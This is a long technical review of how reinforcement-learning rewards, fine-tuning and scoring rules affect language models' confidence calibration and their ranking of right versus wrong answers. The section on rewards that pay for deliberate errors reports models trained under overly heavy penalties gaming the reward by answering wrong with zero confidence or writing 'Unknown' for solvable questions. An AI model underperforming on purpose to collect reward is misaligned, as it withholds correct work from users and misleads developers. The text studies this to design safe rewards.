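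The low ECE in the first row is little evidence that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Luo and colleagues compared the models on questions that all of them got right or all of them got wrong. The RLCR model's average confidence was 45% on the right answers and 39% on the wrong ones, so it had mostly learned to report its average accuracy.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

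A Brier score would be a very poor reward on its own, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. A real attempt at a hard question usually scores worse. When Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with only a Brier or log score as the reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

Adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if the reward is large enough. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier penalty. A model that has probability p of being correct, and reports it honestly, then earns p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, which earns 0. If the developer instead uses the log score, without doubling it, a deliberate error earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

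To find which rewards are safe, let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the reward is proper, the best expected reward for an answer with chance c is

c · f(c) + (1 − c) · g(c)

and its slope is f(c) − g(c). Trying harder therefore never hurts as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. With k times the Brier penalty, the difference is 1 − k + 2kc, which stays at or above zero for all c only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the heaviest penalty that is still safe.

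Tan and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions about several source texts, two of which are missing. They sorted the questions by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
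| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of an answer. This is better for a user than a confident mistake, but the model also withheld answers it would have got right.

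The theory shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, but it reduced accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath, another set. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe also lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, to 33% instead of 53%. That reward penalises overconfidence more severely than RLCR does.

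### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, and Ma and colleagues argue that this makes accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are right more often than the others. Training can lower its average confidence by making the more confident responses less frequent, but the model then gives fewer correct answers. The conflict affects individual training steps but not the optimum, since RLCR's reward is still highest for a model that is both accurate and calibrated.

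Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) divides each response into a reasoning part, which includes the answer, and a confidence part. The reasoning tokens get the usual reward for correctness, and the confidence tokens get a reward based on how close the stated confidence is to a target. Neither reward affects the other part's tokens. The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was right and the share of right answers among the eight that the model sampled for the same question. The share varies less between samples than the correctness of a single answer, which makes training more stable.

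On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Its accuracy was about four percentage points higher than RLCR's, and its calibration was slightly better. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

Fan and colleagues confirmed DCPO's gain in accuracy on mathematics but not its gain in calibration. In their runs, DCPO reached 72.2% accuracy, higher than RLVR and RLCR, but its ECE of 0.217 was the worst of the three.

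One possible reason is that DCPO uses the absolute distance to the target, which is not a proper score. If an answer is right 75% of the time and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is about 87.5% when the answer is right and 37.5% when it is wrong. A confidence of 87.5% minimises the average distance, because the target takes that value three times out of four. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach gives the right confidence, but the proof assumes a proper score. Squaring the distance would satisfy that assumption.

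### Rewarding good selection

Luo and colleagues reward a model for how well its confidence ranks its answers, instead of for calibration. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), aims to reduce the area under the risk-coverage curve. That area is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident, the three most confident, and so on up to the full set. A mistake adds more to the area when the model ranks it higher, because it counts in more of these groups.

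With five answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. RLSR gives a correct answer a reward equal to its weight and a wrong answer a penalty of the same size. The area itself only penalises errors, so Luo and colleagues added the positive reward to let the model learn from its correct answers too. In their experiments, each ranking covered 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions.

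The table shows accuracy among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, for Qwen2.5-7B on questions like those in training.

| Training | Facts from several paragraphs | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| RLVR | 45.5% | 72.2% |
| RLCR | 53.5% | 76.7% |
| RLSR | 66.0% | 78.8% |

RLSR helped a great deal on the factual questions but only a little on mathematics. On the factual questions that all the models got right or all got wrong, average confidence with RLSR was 89% for right answers and 52% for wrong ones. That gap was 37 points, compared with 6 for RLCR.

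RLSR does not train a model to be calibrated because, as Tan and colleagues point out, its reward is not a proper score. A higher rank raises the average reward for an answer with a 55% chance of being right as well as for one with a 95% chance, so the reward for a single answer does not push the model to rank the weaker one lower. A developer who uses RLSR therefore needs held-out questions to find out how often answers at a given confidence are right. On MedQA, the threshold that Luo and colleagues chose for 75% accuracy gave 78.9% on the test questions, but the model answered only 3% of them.

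### Confidence without written numbers

RLCR, DCPO and RLSR all train a confidence that the model writes as text, and Fan and colleagues identify two problems with this. The first is random variation. If a model writes 70% half the time and 90% half the time for answers that are right 80% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always wrote 80%. Models can avoid this by always writing the same number, but in practice they use only a handful of numbers. This causes the second problem, which is that many right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

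The second drawback is a less informative training signal. Reinforcement learning scores the number the model wrote but does not indicate whether a slightly higher or lower one would have been better.

Their method, CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), reserves two tokens that have no other use, H and L. After the answer and a short analysis, the software reads the logits of both tokens and computes the confidence as σ(z_H − z_L), where σ is the S-shaped function from the DPO loss. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and computing it requires no sampling. Because the confidence is a smooth function of the model's parameters, training can directly reduce its squared distance from a target, just as pretraining reduces its loss. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

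Fan and colleagues counted how many different thresholds each method offered and measured accuracy on the most confident half of the answers.

| Method | Thresholds, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Thresholds, programming | Accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 21 | 92.7% | 17 | 79.7% |
| RLCR | 15 | 95.2% | 12 | 80.9% |
| DCPO | 22 | 95.8% | 10 | 86.3% |
| CREDO | 372 | 98.6% | 932 | 88.5% |

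Written confidences take so few values that a user can't choose a threshold to answer an arbitrary share of questions. On programming problems, half of DCPO's answers had its highest confidence, so no threshold could select only the best tenth. CREDO's models were also more accurate overall, which explains part of their lead in the table.

Some of the benefit is available without retraining. Fan and colleagues averaged all the numbers a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one it wrote. For the RLVR model on mathematics, this raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 but barely lowered the ECE, from 0.199 to 0.192.

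### Fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

A developer can also keep the reinforcement learning unchanged and add a training stage after it. Xie and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning on seven tasks to Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. The training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" paired with the correct reply, "Yes" or "No". Supervised fine-tuning favours calibrated probabilities for the reasons given earlier.

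For mathematics and trivia, the training data consisted only of the model's own correct responses, because training on text by other writers can disturb what the model has learned. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on the dataset's solutions reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

Xie and colleagues also trained versions with GRPO and with DPO on the same data. The figures are averages over the seven tasks.

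| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| With more GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| With DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

The ECE also fell a little with GRPO and DPO, but mostly because accuracy rose closer to the confidences, which stayed too high. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the ranking, which a single temperature could not have done for the "Yes" and "No" probabilities. The gain in accuracy came largely from multiple-choice tasks such as HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. Accuracy on trivia without documents fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. The tests also used the training tasks, which favours the method.

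### How current models score when errors cost points

One prominent benchmark already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of precise factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The net score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

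which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a threshold of 0.5. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth.

Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, has since removed questions that had become too easy. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

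The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly correctly or declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.2's rate follows from its other two figures. Out of 100 questions, it gets 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, which leaves 9 partly right or unanswered. The rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%.

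Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at about 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, and its name suggests that it has under two billion parameters. A model evidently doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate, since it can decline to answer nearly everything it isn't sure of.

The two rankings differ because the hallucination rate, unlike the net score, ignores the questions a model got right. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% needs an accuracy of about 65% to reach a net score of 64, so neither Gemini model can be much more accurate than that.

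A high hallucination rate can result from good judgement under the net score. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each of 30 answers. If it gives them all, it gets 18 right and 12 wrong and gains 6 points. The 12 errors raise its hallucination rate, but the 18 correct answers are not included in it.

Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that has 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, out of 100 questions.

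| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 67 | 58 |
| 3 points | 43 | 55 |
| 9 points | −29 | 46 |

The last two rows are somewhat unfair to Claude Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if the instructions had specified a heavier penalty. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to specify the threshold.

Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. Under this weighting, a model can lower its index score by answering one more question correctly. If Claude Fable 5.2 turned one of its 9 unanswered or partly right questions into a correct answer, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point, but its hallucination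 rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, almost three points, so the test's contribution to its index score would fall slightly.

### Access and checkable answers

Only developers and people with open models can change what training rewards. A hospital that uses a closed model has to rely on methods that work on outputs, such as rescaling and thresholds. Grading is easier to change because benchmark organisers don't need access to a model's parameters. Users can also write a confidence threshold into the prompt, although Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would adjust their answers to it correctly.

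The training experiments described here used models with at most about eight billion parameters. They show that the methods can work, but not how much they would improve the largest models, whose training is longer and mixes many kinds of reward.

RLCR, DCPO, RLSR and CREDO also need a way to check each answer during training. Rescaling and thresholds usually need checked answers too, but often only a few hundred. Luo and colleagues say open-ended writing and long conversations are outside their method's scope. Grading errors also carry over into the model's confidence. If a checker accepts one in ten wrong answers, a model that is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 64% of the time, and a proper score will train it to report 64% confidence.

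For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any response with a false statement as an error, though they accept that some responses contain more errors than others. Fan and colleagues propose training CREDO's confidence on graded scores instead of right-or-wrong labels, but they have not tried it. Tan and colleagues cite another approach that has the model attach a confidence to every sentence and gives each confidence a log score based on whether a judge finds the sentence factual.

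## Does training spoil the ranking of answers or only the scale?

Rescaling and thresholds both depend on a post-trained model still giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Suppose a base model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Further training might raise the two confidences to 99% and 95%. These confidences would be too high, but Platt scaling can restore the original figures. A threshold between 95% and 99% would still select the more accurate half, which has an error rate of 10%.

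Training might instead raise every confidence to 99%. The best correction would then give all 100 answers their average accuracy, 75%. The ECE would be zero, but no threshold could bring the error rate below 25%. A developer could recover the ranking only with new information, such as a second model's answers, or with more training.

In theory, training could spoil the ranking or only the scale. A reward for pleasant wording can lead a model to rank a wrong answer first, as in the earlier example that no temperature could fix. Dual-Align (Luo and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Confidence drift could leave the ranking intact, while process drift could change it.

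### Chat models still rank their answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two wordings of the instructions. They used the probability of the chosen answer letter as the model's confidence. Most models were clearly overconfident. Even so, for the ten most accurate models, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording. For the other four, they did so in only 20 of 40.

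| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with calibration error. The second correlation is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. More capable models therefore ranked their answers better without being better calibrated. Using this ranking to decide when to abstain substantially improved scores when wrong answers lost one or two points, even with a threshold chosen from only 20 labelled questions.

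Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty but does not erase it. But they tested no base models, so their results don't show how much of the original ranking survived. SOLAR and Mixtral were more accurate than Llama 3 8B but ranked their answers much worse. Post-training may have damaged their rankings more, or their base models may have already ranked answers poorly.

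Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in five newer models, with results averaged over seven tasks. The table gives the AUROC for raw label probabilities, and both the AUROC and ECE for probabilities normalised over the permitted labels.

| Model | AUROC, raw | AUROC, normalised | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.538 | 0.749 | 0.256 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.654 | 0.786 | 0.159 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.111 |
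| Qwen3 4B | 0.755 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.799 | 0.810 | 0.116 |

Some of the apparent damage to the ranking comes from how one reads the probabilities. When Gemma-3 4B sorted news articles by topic, its raw probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.427, worse than guessing, but normalising them raised it to 0.718. The raw probability presumably also reflects uncertainty about the answer's format, which He and colleagues separated from uncertainty about the answer itself.

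### The same model before and after training

Researchers have to compare the same model before and after training to find out how training affects its ranking of answers. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further, its average AUROC barely changed with GRPO and fell by 0.02 with DPO, but the changes on individual tasks were larger and went in both directions. With DPO, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 on school mathematics and rose from 0.829 to 0.851 on trivia. The mathematics result is less reliable than the trivia result because the model got only about 6% of the mathematics problems wrong.

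Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, used RLVR to train three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several sources. They tested the models on HotpotQA and three other question sets. To measure confidence, they sampled 16 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and computed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across meanings. Confidence is 1 if all 16 answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings.

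The last row of the table concerns stated confidence and covers only HotpotQA. It comes from the original RLCR experiments, whose results *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces.

| Model | Confidence | AUROC before RLVR | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement among samples | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement among samples | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.259 | 0.258 |
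| Mistral-7B | Agreement among samples | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.201 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stated | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

RLVR hardly changed how well agreement among samples ranked the questions. For Llama, the AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.809 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.736 to 0.696 on questions people had typed into a search engine, so the effect may depend on how similar the test questions are to the training data. However, these models had already been post-trained, and 10,000 questions is a small amount of further training.

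Stated confidence provided little ranking for training to spoil. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced RLCR, the model trained with RLVR stated confidences between 85% and 100% on every kind of question. Its ECE still improved because its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, closer to those figures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when standard reinforcement learning rewarded calibration directly, the Brier score and ECE of the stated confidences improved during training while their AUROC, which measures ranking, declined.

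The AUROC fell most in these comparisons when confidence was measured before the model started to reason. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. They tested how well the concentration of the model's probabilities for the first token of its solution predicted whether it would solve the problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AUROC fell from 0.613 before training to 0.255 after.

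An AUROC so far below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Reversing it again would give 0.745, which is better than before training. No positive temperature can do that, and the user would need labelled problems to discover the reversal. The first token of a long solution may also reflect how the model tends to open solutions more than its chance of finishing one correctly.

### Counting confident errors

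Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, and found 10 to 35 times as many after post-training. This is a serious problem for anyone using a fixed 95% threshold, but it doesn't show that the ranking got worse, because many more errors would also cross the threshold if training raised every confidence score without changing their order.

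The same paper follows Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released the model after each stage of training. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right, of all questions | Confident and wrong, of all questions | Wrong, among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
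| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The error rate among confident answers tripled, but the share of answers that passed the threshold also rose, from 7% to 28%. This error rate (selective risk) normally rises with the share answered (coverage), even when the ranking stays the same. To compare the rankings, one would have to raise the threshold at the later stages until each model answered only 7% of questions.

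Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones, which would mean that the ranking had almost disappeared. This figure deserves little weight because it comes from an experiment on confident errors, and it is unclear whether it covers the other answers. The paper is also inconsistent about accuracy, which instruction tuning raises in one table and lowers in another. Yu and colleagues applied semantic entropy to two of the same instruction-tuned models on trivia questions and measured AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79.

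### Several answers to the same question

An AUROC usually compares answers to different questions. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, compared answers to the same question and found clearer signs of damage to the ranking. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on mathematics with GRPO and measured confidence as the average log probability per token. For each problem, they estimated the chance that a correct solution had higher confidence than a wrong one, then averaged over problems. During training, accuracy rose but this average fell. On the 2025 AIME problems, it was only 0.63 for the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

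Their explanation starts from the objective. Without the division by the standard deviation, and to a first approximation, GRPO's updates increase the average of

(c₁ − c₂)(r₁ − r₂)

over pairs of responses to the same problem, where c is a response's confidence and r is its reward. For a pair with one correct and one wrong response, this is simply the correct response's lead in confidence. The objective therefore pushes in the right direction, but it counts the size of the lead, whereas AUROC depends only on which response is ahead.

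Suppose the correct response leads the incorrect one by 0.20 on one problem and by 0.02 on another. If an update changes these margins to 0.60 and −0.08, the average margin rises from 0.11 to 0.26, but the second pair is now in the wrong order, so the share of correctly ordered pairs falls from 100% to 50%.

The proof shows that GRPO's objective doesn't guarantee a better ranking, not that the ranking must get worse. Wang and colleagues offer a less formal explanation for the decline they observed. They think GRPO overfits easy examples and sharpens the whole distribution, which makes the model more certain of both correct and wrong solutions.

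Their method, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), gives less and less credit for widening a lead that is already large. It also ignores correct solutions to which the base model assigns very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses. It ignores wrong solutions with very high probability too, since these may contain only a small slip. On the same AIME problems, the measure was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger, and accuracy was similar to GRPO's. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep a good ranking if the objective rewards one.

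*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) helps explain why these results look worse than those of Plaut and colleagues. Zenn and Geiping studied Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, post-trained models' more probable responses were usually more accurate. But among 32 responses to the same prompt, probability was a poor guide to which were correct. The correlations between probability and correctness for individual prompts centred on zero, except on MATH500, where they were positive on average.

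A model's confidence can tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones across questions, but not within any single question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, always with 90% confidence, and is right nine times. It answers a hard question ten times, always with 30% confidence, and is right once. Among the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 81, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1, and the two tie in 18. The AUROC is 0.90 overall but 0.5 within each question. These confidences would help a user decide which question to check, but would not help them choose among the ten answers to either question.

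Post-training may have improved the ranking across questions. Zenn and Geiping found that the correlation between a response's probability and its correctness varied more in base models than in post-trained ones. On a test of following instructions, the base models' more probable responses were less often correct. Zenn and Geiping averaged the responses in ten groups before calculating the correlations, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single answers.

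The studies still conflict about the ranking of answers to the same question. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each math problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence, and took a majority vote among them.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions | 59.8% | 54.4% |
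| Distillation (matching a larger model token by token) | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 62.8% |

Only the model trained with GRPO gained much from the selection, although Wang and colleagues had found that GRPO made confidence less useful for this purpose. Both teams used Qwen2.5 models and mathematics problems, but they started from different versions of the model and measured confidence differently. Li and colleagues measured how concentrated the probabilities were among the leading candidates for each token, while Wang and colleagues used the probability of the token the model chose. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because two of the four test sets in the table are AIME exams with 30 problems each.

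### Calibration that costs accuracy

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different boundary between damage that developers can repair and damage they can't. The boundary is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. If it is 60%, a model with 55% accuracy is "calibratable", because it can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy is "non-calibratable", and its ECE has to stay above zero.

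Xiao and colleagues tested four models that had been through RLHF or DPO. A single temperature lowered the models' ECEs from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.11. Light fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions lowered the ECEs to between 0.02 and 0.07 and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points, so the researchers place such models in the calibratable regime. Heavier fine-tuning, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised the Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.09. They attribute the remaining error to the boundary of the calibratable regime.

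The boundary is hard to reconcile with rescaling. Histogram binning could bring the 83% model's ECE close to zero without changing its answers, which would make the model both calibrated and more accurate than the boundary allows. The two regimes can therefore describe only the effects of fine-tuning a model's weights, not of adjusting its outputs afterwards.

These results also don't show whether the ranking survives preference training, because a model can have a low ECE and still rank its answers poorly. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the models' confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones, which would improve the AUROC. However, Xiao and colleagues measured only ECE, accuracy and how often the models preferred better responses. Even if the ranking did improve, the models may have learned it from the 3,000 labelled questions instead of recovering a ranking that preference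 training had damaged.

### Testing successive checkpoints

A decisive test would follow one model from pretraining through every later stage. At each checkpoint, it would measure AUROC and ECE on the same questions with the same kind of confidence, and fit a temperature. If training changes only the scale, ECE should rise, AUROC should stay level, and the fitted temperature should remove most of the added calibration error. If training damages the ranking, AUROC should fall, and rescaling could lower ECE only by pushing the confidences towards the model's average accuracy.

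ECE and AUROC can favour different methods, so reporting only one would be misleading. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B to judge its answers. After 80 training steps, RLCR had the lowest ECE, but another method had the highest AUROC.

AUROC can fall even when a model improves. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and 50% to 20 more wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.83. After further training, it answers those last 20 questions correctly with 90% confidence. All its confidences are now equal, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. But its error rate over all 100 questions is now 10%, while before training it was 12.5% even on the 80 most confident answers. The test should therefore also compare selective risk at equal coverage, and compute a separate AUROC over the questions that the model gets right at every checkpoint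 or wrong at every checkpoint.

Ties need separate treatment too. AUROC gives half credit for them, and *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that gives none. For the base model in the example at the start of this section, with confidences of 90% and 60%, the AUROC is 0.70, but the right answer has strictly higher confidence in only 48% of pairs. However, the stricter measure penalizes ties and reversals equally, even though they need different fixes. If two probabilities both round to 1.0, their logits may still differ, and reading the logits would then recover the order, but the extra precision can't correct a reversal.

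Finally, the test should separate comparisons across questions from comparisons within them, and it should include intermediate checkpoints. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does both for a Qwen2.5-7B agent, which works through tasks in several steps, as it learns to report calibrated confidence. In one run, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.651 before training to 0.677 at checkpoint 40 and 0.745 at checkpoint 80, then fell to 0.673 at checkpoint 120. Comparing only the first and last figures would have missed most of the gain and the later drop.

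Researchers could run the whole test on Tülu 3, since its developers have released a checkpoint from each stage. That would still leave the largest models untested. The before-and-after AUROC comparisons described here used models with at most about eight billion parameters, and among the chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested, the most capable ranked their answers best.

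## Which signal best predicts a correct answer?

One measure of confidence can rank a model's answers well while another ranks the same model's answers badly. In the RLVR experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, for example, agreement among samples ranked answers well, but stated confidence ranked them no better than chance.

The signals also differ in how much computation they need and what access to the model they require. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) compares confidence methods for models that answer questions about images, and groups them by whether they require only the model's text, its token probabilities or its internal states. The table groups six signals the same way.

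| Signal | What the score is | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of the answer's tokens | None | Token probabilities |
| Self-evaluation | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is right | One short request | Token probabilities |
| Sample agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | Several full answers | Text |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of repeated answers over meanings | Several full answers and a model to compare them | Text |
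| Stated confidence | Number the model writes | A few tokens | Text |
| Activation classifier | Prediction from the model's internal state | Almost none after training | Internal states and labelled answers |

### Token probabilities and self-evaluation

For a multiple-choice question, the simplest score is the probability of the chosen letter. A longer answer has a probability for each token, and one can add up or average their logarithms. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares both methods with self-evaluation on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test. The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

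| Score | Phi-2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities averaged | 0.269 | 0.427 |
| Log probabilities added up | 0.228 | 0.582 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.204 | 0.370 |

Adding the logarithms worked better than averaging them for Phi-2 but much worse for the DeepSeek model. Self-evaluation worked best for both. But always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so none of the signals gave useful probabilities for the DeepSeek model, though they might still have helped rank its answers.

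Kadavath and colleagues developed self-evaluation for open-ended questions, with "True" and "False" as the options instead of "Yes" and "No". They also showed the model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them. This improved its judgement considerably on short answers, but less on computer programs and long mathematical solutions.

Models have difficulty judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right from wrong in answers by smaller models than in their own. This makes sense because a model's wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible, and the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake can also keep the model from detecting it.

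### Agreement and semantic entropy

To measure sample agreement, the user asks the same question several times and counts how many answers match, which requires no access to probabilities. The score is coarse when there are few samples. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three and counts how many agree with the model's most probable answer, so the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

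Counting matches is harder when the answers are sentences, because the same answer can take many forms. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues described its use for detecting false answers in *Nature* in 2024. A common version has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten at a temperature of 1.
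2. Use a small language model to compare the answers, and put two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p log p.

Suppose a model answers "Which river runs through Vienna?" ten times. It writes "Danube" four times, "The Danube" twice, "It's the Danube" once, "The Rhine" twice and "The Elbe" once. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

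−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80

Counting each wording as a different answer would raise the entropy to 1.47 and make the model look much less certain than it is. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to log 10, or 2.30, when every meaning is different.

Semantic entropy and agreement usually rank questions similarly, but semantic entropy also depends on the less common answers. If six of ten answers share a meaning, agreement is 60% regardless of the other four. The entropy is 0.67 if those four share a second meaning and 1.23 if each has a different meaning.

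Both scores rely on the question having one right answer. Kadavath and colleagues cite an example from the AI researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, but almost all its samples would differ, so both scores would indicate high uncertainty.

### Stated confidence

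Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute and works with any model that can follow instructions, but the numbers depend on how the user asks. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested several prompts with GPT-3.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The ECE was 0.234 when the model gave its answer and confidence together, and 0.340 when it gave the confidence in a second message. The ECE fell to 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each and only the most probable one was kept.

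Tian and colleagues got the idea from the finding that considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people. Having GPT-3.5 reason step by step before answering did not help, and its ECE was 0.323.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single prompt wording to collect stated confidence. A poor result may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model. Training also affects stated confidence, since reward models can favour confident wording and a proper scoring rule can correct this bias.

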